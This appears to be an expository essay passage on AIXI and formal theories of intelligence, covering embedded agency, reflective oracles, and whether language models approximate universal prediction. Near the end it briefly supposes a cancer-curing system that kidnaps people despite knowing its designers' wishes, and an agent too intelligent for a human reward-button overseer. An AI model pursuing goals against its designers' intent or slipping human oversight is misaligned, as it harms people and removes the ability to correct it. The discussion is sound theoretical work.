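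Soares compares this to the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine must be a hoax. A person was indeed hiding inside, but part of Poe's argument was that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's 1950 paper showed how a machine could play perfectly, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came 46 years later. Soares thinks someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

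This shows that people who cannot solve a problem in principle will have trouble checking a practical solution, but not that they cannot produce one. Evolution had no definition of the task, yet it produced people who can find and even manufacture diamonds.

### Intelligence with limited computation

Unlimited computing may also remove the main difficulty. A strong chess player finds a good move after considering relatively few positions, and this efficiency is arguably a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Genewein and colleagues give some support to this view, observing that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in almost every realistic task, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently.

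Another commenter on Soares's essay suspected that the diamond puzzle arises from thinking of intelligence as something like AIXI, with one true model of the world. An agent with limited resources would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision justified the extra resources. It would never have to transfer its goal to a final model, but it would need to ensure that "carbon" referred to the same thing in all of them. The commenter expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve this.

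Soares replied that programmers in the 1970s could also have said that only complicated, improvised rules would work. They would have been wrong, because probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, later replaced a whole class of such rules. Cannell answered that graphical models had taken over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while neural networks were replacing hand-written rules almost everywhere.

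Soares expected a programmer from the future to be able to explain how an AI builds its model of the world. He asked whether Cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The developers of today's language models would have to say something much closer to that. So developers built capable AI without the missing concepts, though they also know less about what their models will do than Soares wanted them to.

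Hutter raised a more fundamental objection to his own theory, based on Ω, a number whose binary digits encode the answers to questions that no general method can settle, such as whether a given program ever stops. The first n digits answer about 2ⁿ such questions, so 20 digits would answer about a million. The time needed to find the digits grows faster than any computable function of n. Evolution has performed an enormous amount of computation, and Hutter wondered whether this might have left something like Ω in human genes, guiding how people reason. If so, nobody could derive an efficient AI from a short definition alone, though designers could copy the missing information from genes or brains.

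This worry is about efficiency. A short definition could correctly describe ideal behaviour even if it were a hopeless starting point for building anything. In 2012 Hutter still saw no reason in principle why ideal rational behaviour should not have a simple description. His view is compatible with practical intelligence being complicated.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI relates to its environment as a person relates to a video game. The person watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can change how the person thinks. A real AI system runs on a computer inside its environment, where somebody can unplug it or edit its code. AIXI cannot represent this exactly, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. For the same reason, if two AIXIs play against each other, neither can consider an environment that contains the other, so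 many of the theory's results no longer apply. Hutter thought a satisfactory solution to this problem should be worth a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

One obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts, as parts of a single sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. They consider a very simple environment where each percept repeats the agent's latest action. A person would soon notice the pattern, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict it reliably, and the probability it gives to the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If that probability were 0.9 in 100 cycles, for example, the joint probability of those percepts would be only about 0.00003. The ordinary AIXI prior avoids this because it always keeps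 some weight on the program that copies the action.

The failure occurs because some programs stop printing, so joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to receiving no percept at all. It does not come to expect the wrong percept. If the designer scales up the other probabilities to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this also works for random environments. Even without this scaling, the failure may never occur in practice, because their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, while joint AIXI would choose its own.

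They consider reflective AIXI a better repair. Both the agent and its environments can consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device used in the theory of AIQI. The agent therefore belongs to the set of environments it considers. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues went further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour along with everything around it. The agent's choices then become evidence about other agents that resemble it. Suppose two copies of the agent can each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of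 its own always expects to gain by defecting. If it instead believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability p, the expected results are:

```
cooperate:  3p
defect:     p + 5(1 − p)
```

Cooperating is then better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%. The universal prior favors a high p, because similar agents are shorter to describe together. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, while two copies of the same agent take little more than 1,000.

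For agents to predict each other correctly, each must include the other's policy among its hypotheses. But adding a policy to one agent's hypotheses can change that agent's own policy, which the other agent must then include, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor for which this process reaches a consistent end. Their solution requires all the agents to use the same oracle, whose answers are consistent from the start, and the agents remain incomputable. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely modify itself. Treating actions as evidence can make a dogmatic prior worse, because an agent may take any departure from its routine as a sign that it is in a universe with low rewards.

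AIXI's separation from its environment is a serious fault, but researchers have been able to state the fault exactly and prove which changes remove parts of it. This would have been hard to do with an informal idea of intelligence.

### Which worlds should count

People want AI that works in their own world, whereas AIXI maximises average reward over all computable ones. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. The Legg–Hutter score gives a hospital and a meaningless puzzle the same weight if their shortest programs have the same length. A designer could count only tasks of present or future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and somebody would have to decide which tasks qualify. A softer approach is to choose a reference machine that makes familiar worlds short to describe, but the designer would still have to decide which machine to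 use.

If AIXI had read a large part of the internet before its first action, it would already have discarded most worlds that are unlike ours. This would help it predict but may not be enough for it to choose well, since Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can persist through any amount of experience that the robot gathers in the depot. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it.

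### Building capable systems first

Language-model developers already do something similar, though they did not get the idea from AIXI. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory of universal agents is arguably not the main force behind modern AI, and that nobody has derived practical, scalable algorithms from it. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine. Meanwhile, AI systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

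The theory did have some influence. According to Soares, the founders of DeepMind named the completion of Legg's thesis as one of four signs that the time had come to work on general AI.

Genewein and colleagues also argue that developers may be approximating part of AIXI without intending to. In more detail, the argument is:

1. Developers measure a language model's errors in predicting text by log-loss. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of p, the loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for 1/1,024.
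2. The total loss is also the length to which the model could compress the text, not counting the space needed to store the model. Training a model to predict better therefore trains it to compress better.
3. The universal prior favours the shortest programs, so it represents an ideal form of compression. A larger model with more data and computing power can get closer to this ideal.
4. Text from the internet covers a huge range of environments and tasks, so the model has to learn to predict many of them.
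5. A good enough predictor can do most of AIXI's work, as AIQI illustrates. Developers can add planning by letting the model search through possible actions before it chooses one.

Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They do not know how far current agent software, or training with rewards, provides the planning that AIXI's formula requires. They also note that today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

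Meulemans and colleagues also see a resemblance, since their agents and language models both predict actions and observations in one sequence. But their agents update exact probabilities over one continuous lifetime, while developers train networks by making small adjustments on separate pieces of data. It is still unknown whether this training can produce predictions like those of an agent that prefers simple explanations. A network with a low loss predicts its data well, but may do so for reasons that have little to do with AIXI's prior.

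The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why pretraining works than as evidence that anyone needed the theory. Human text may also help in a way the definition does not capture. If evolution did store hard-won information in people, as Hutter feared, their writing probably contains some of it.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that poorly understood methods might lead to superintelligence, but thought it unlikely that people could then align such a system with human interests. The success of language models does not refute this claim about alignment, because it concerns what the models can do. But it means the case for formal theory now rests mostly on safety, and on whether testing and training will be enough to control systems that nobody fully understands.

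### Defining intelligence and defining the goal

Hutter's original argument has two unknowns, the environment and the goal. AIXI handles the environment through its prior but leaves the goal to whoever supplies the reward. The Legg–Hutter score also leaves the goal open, because it averages over all computable ways of giving rewards. A high score means that an agent is good at pursuing many different goals, but it does not determine which goal the agent should have.

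Greater intelligence does not fill this gap. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people understand the role of sex in natural selection and still use contraception. Similarly, a system built to cure cancer might understand that its designers didn't want it to kidnap people for experiments, and do it anyway if its goal did not rule this out. Soares and Fallenstein therefore treat learning what people value as a separate problem from designing an agent that reliably pursues the goal it is given.

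The two problems still affect each other. People can define diamond exactly, but AIXI can pursue it only through rewards, so someone would have to watch the agent and press a button whenever it seemed to be making diamonds. Soares doubts that this will always work when the agent is much more intelligent than the person with the button. A better definition of an agent could remove the need for the button, but it would not help the parcel firm decide how much inconvenience to pedestrians a faster delivery is worth.
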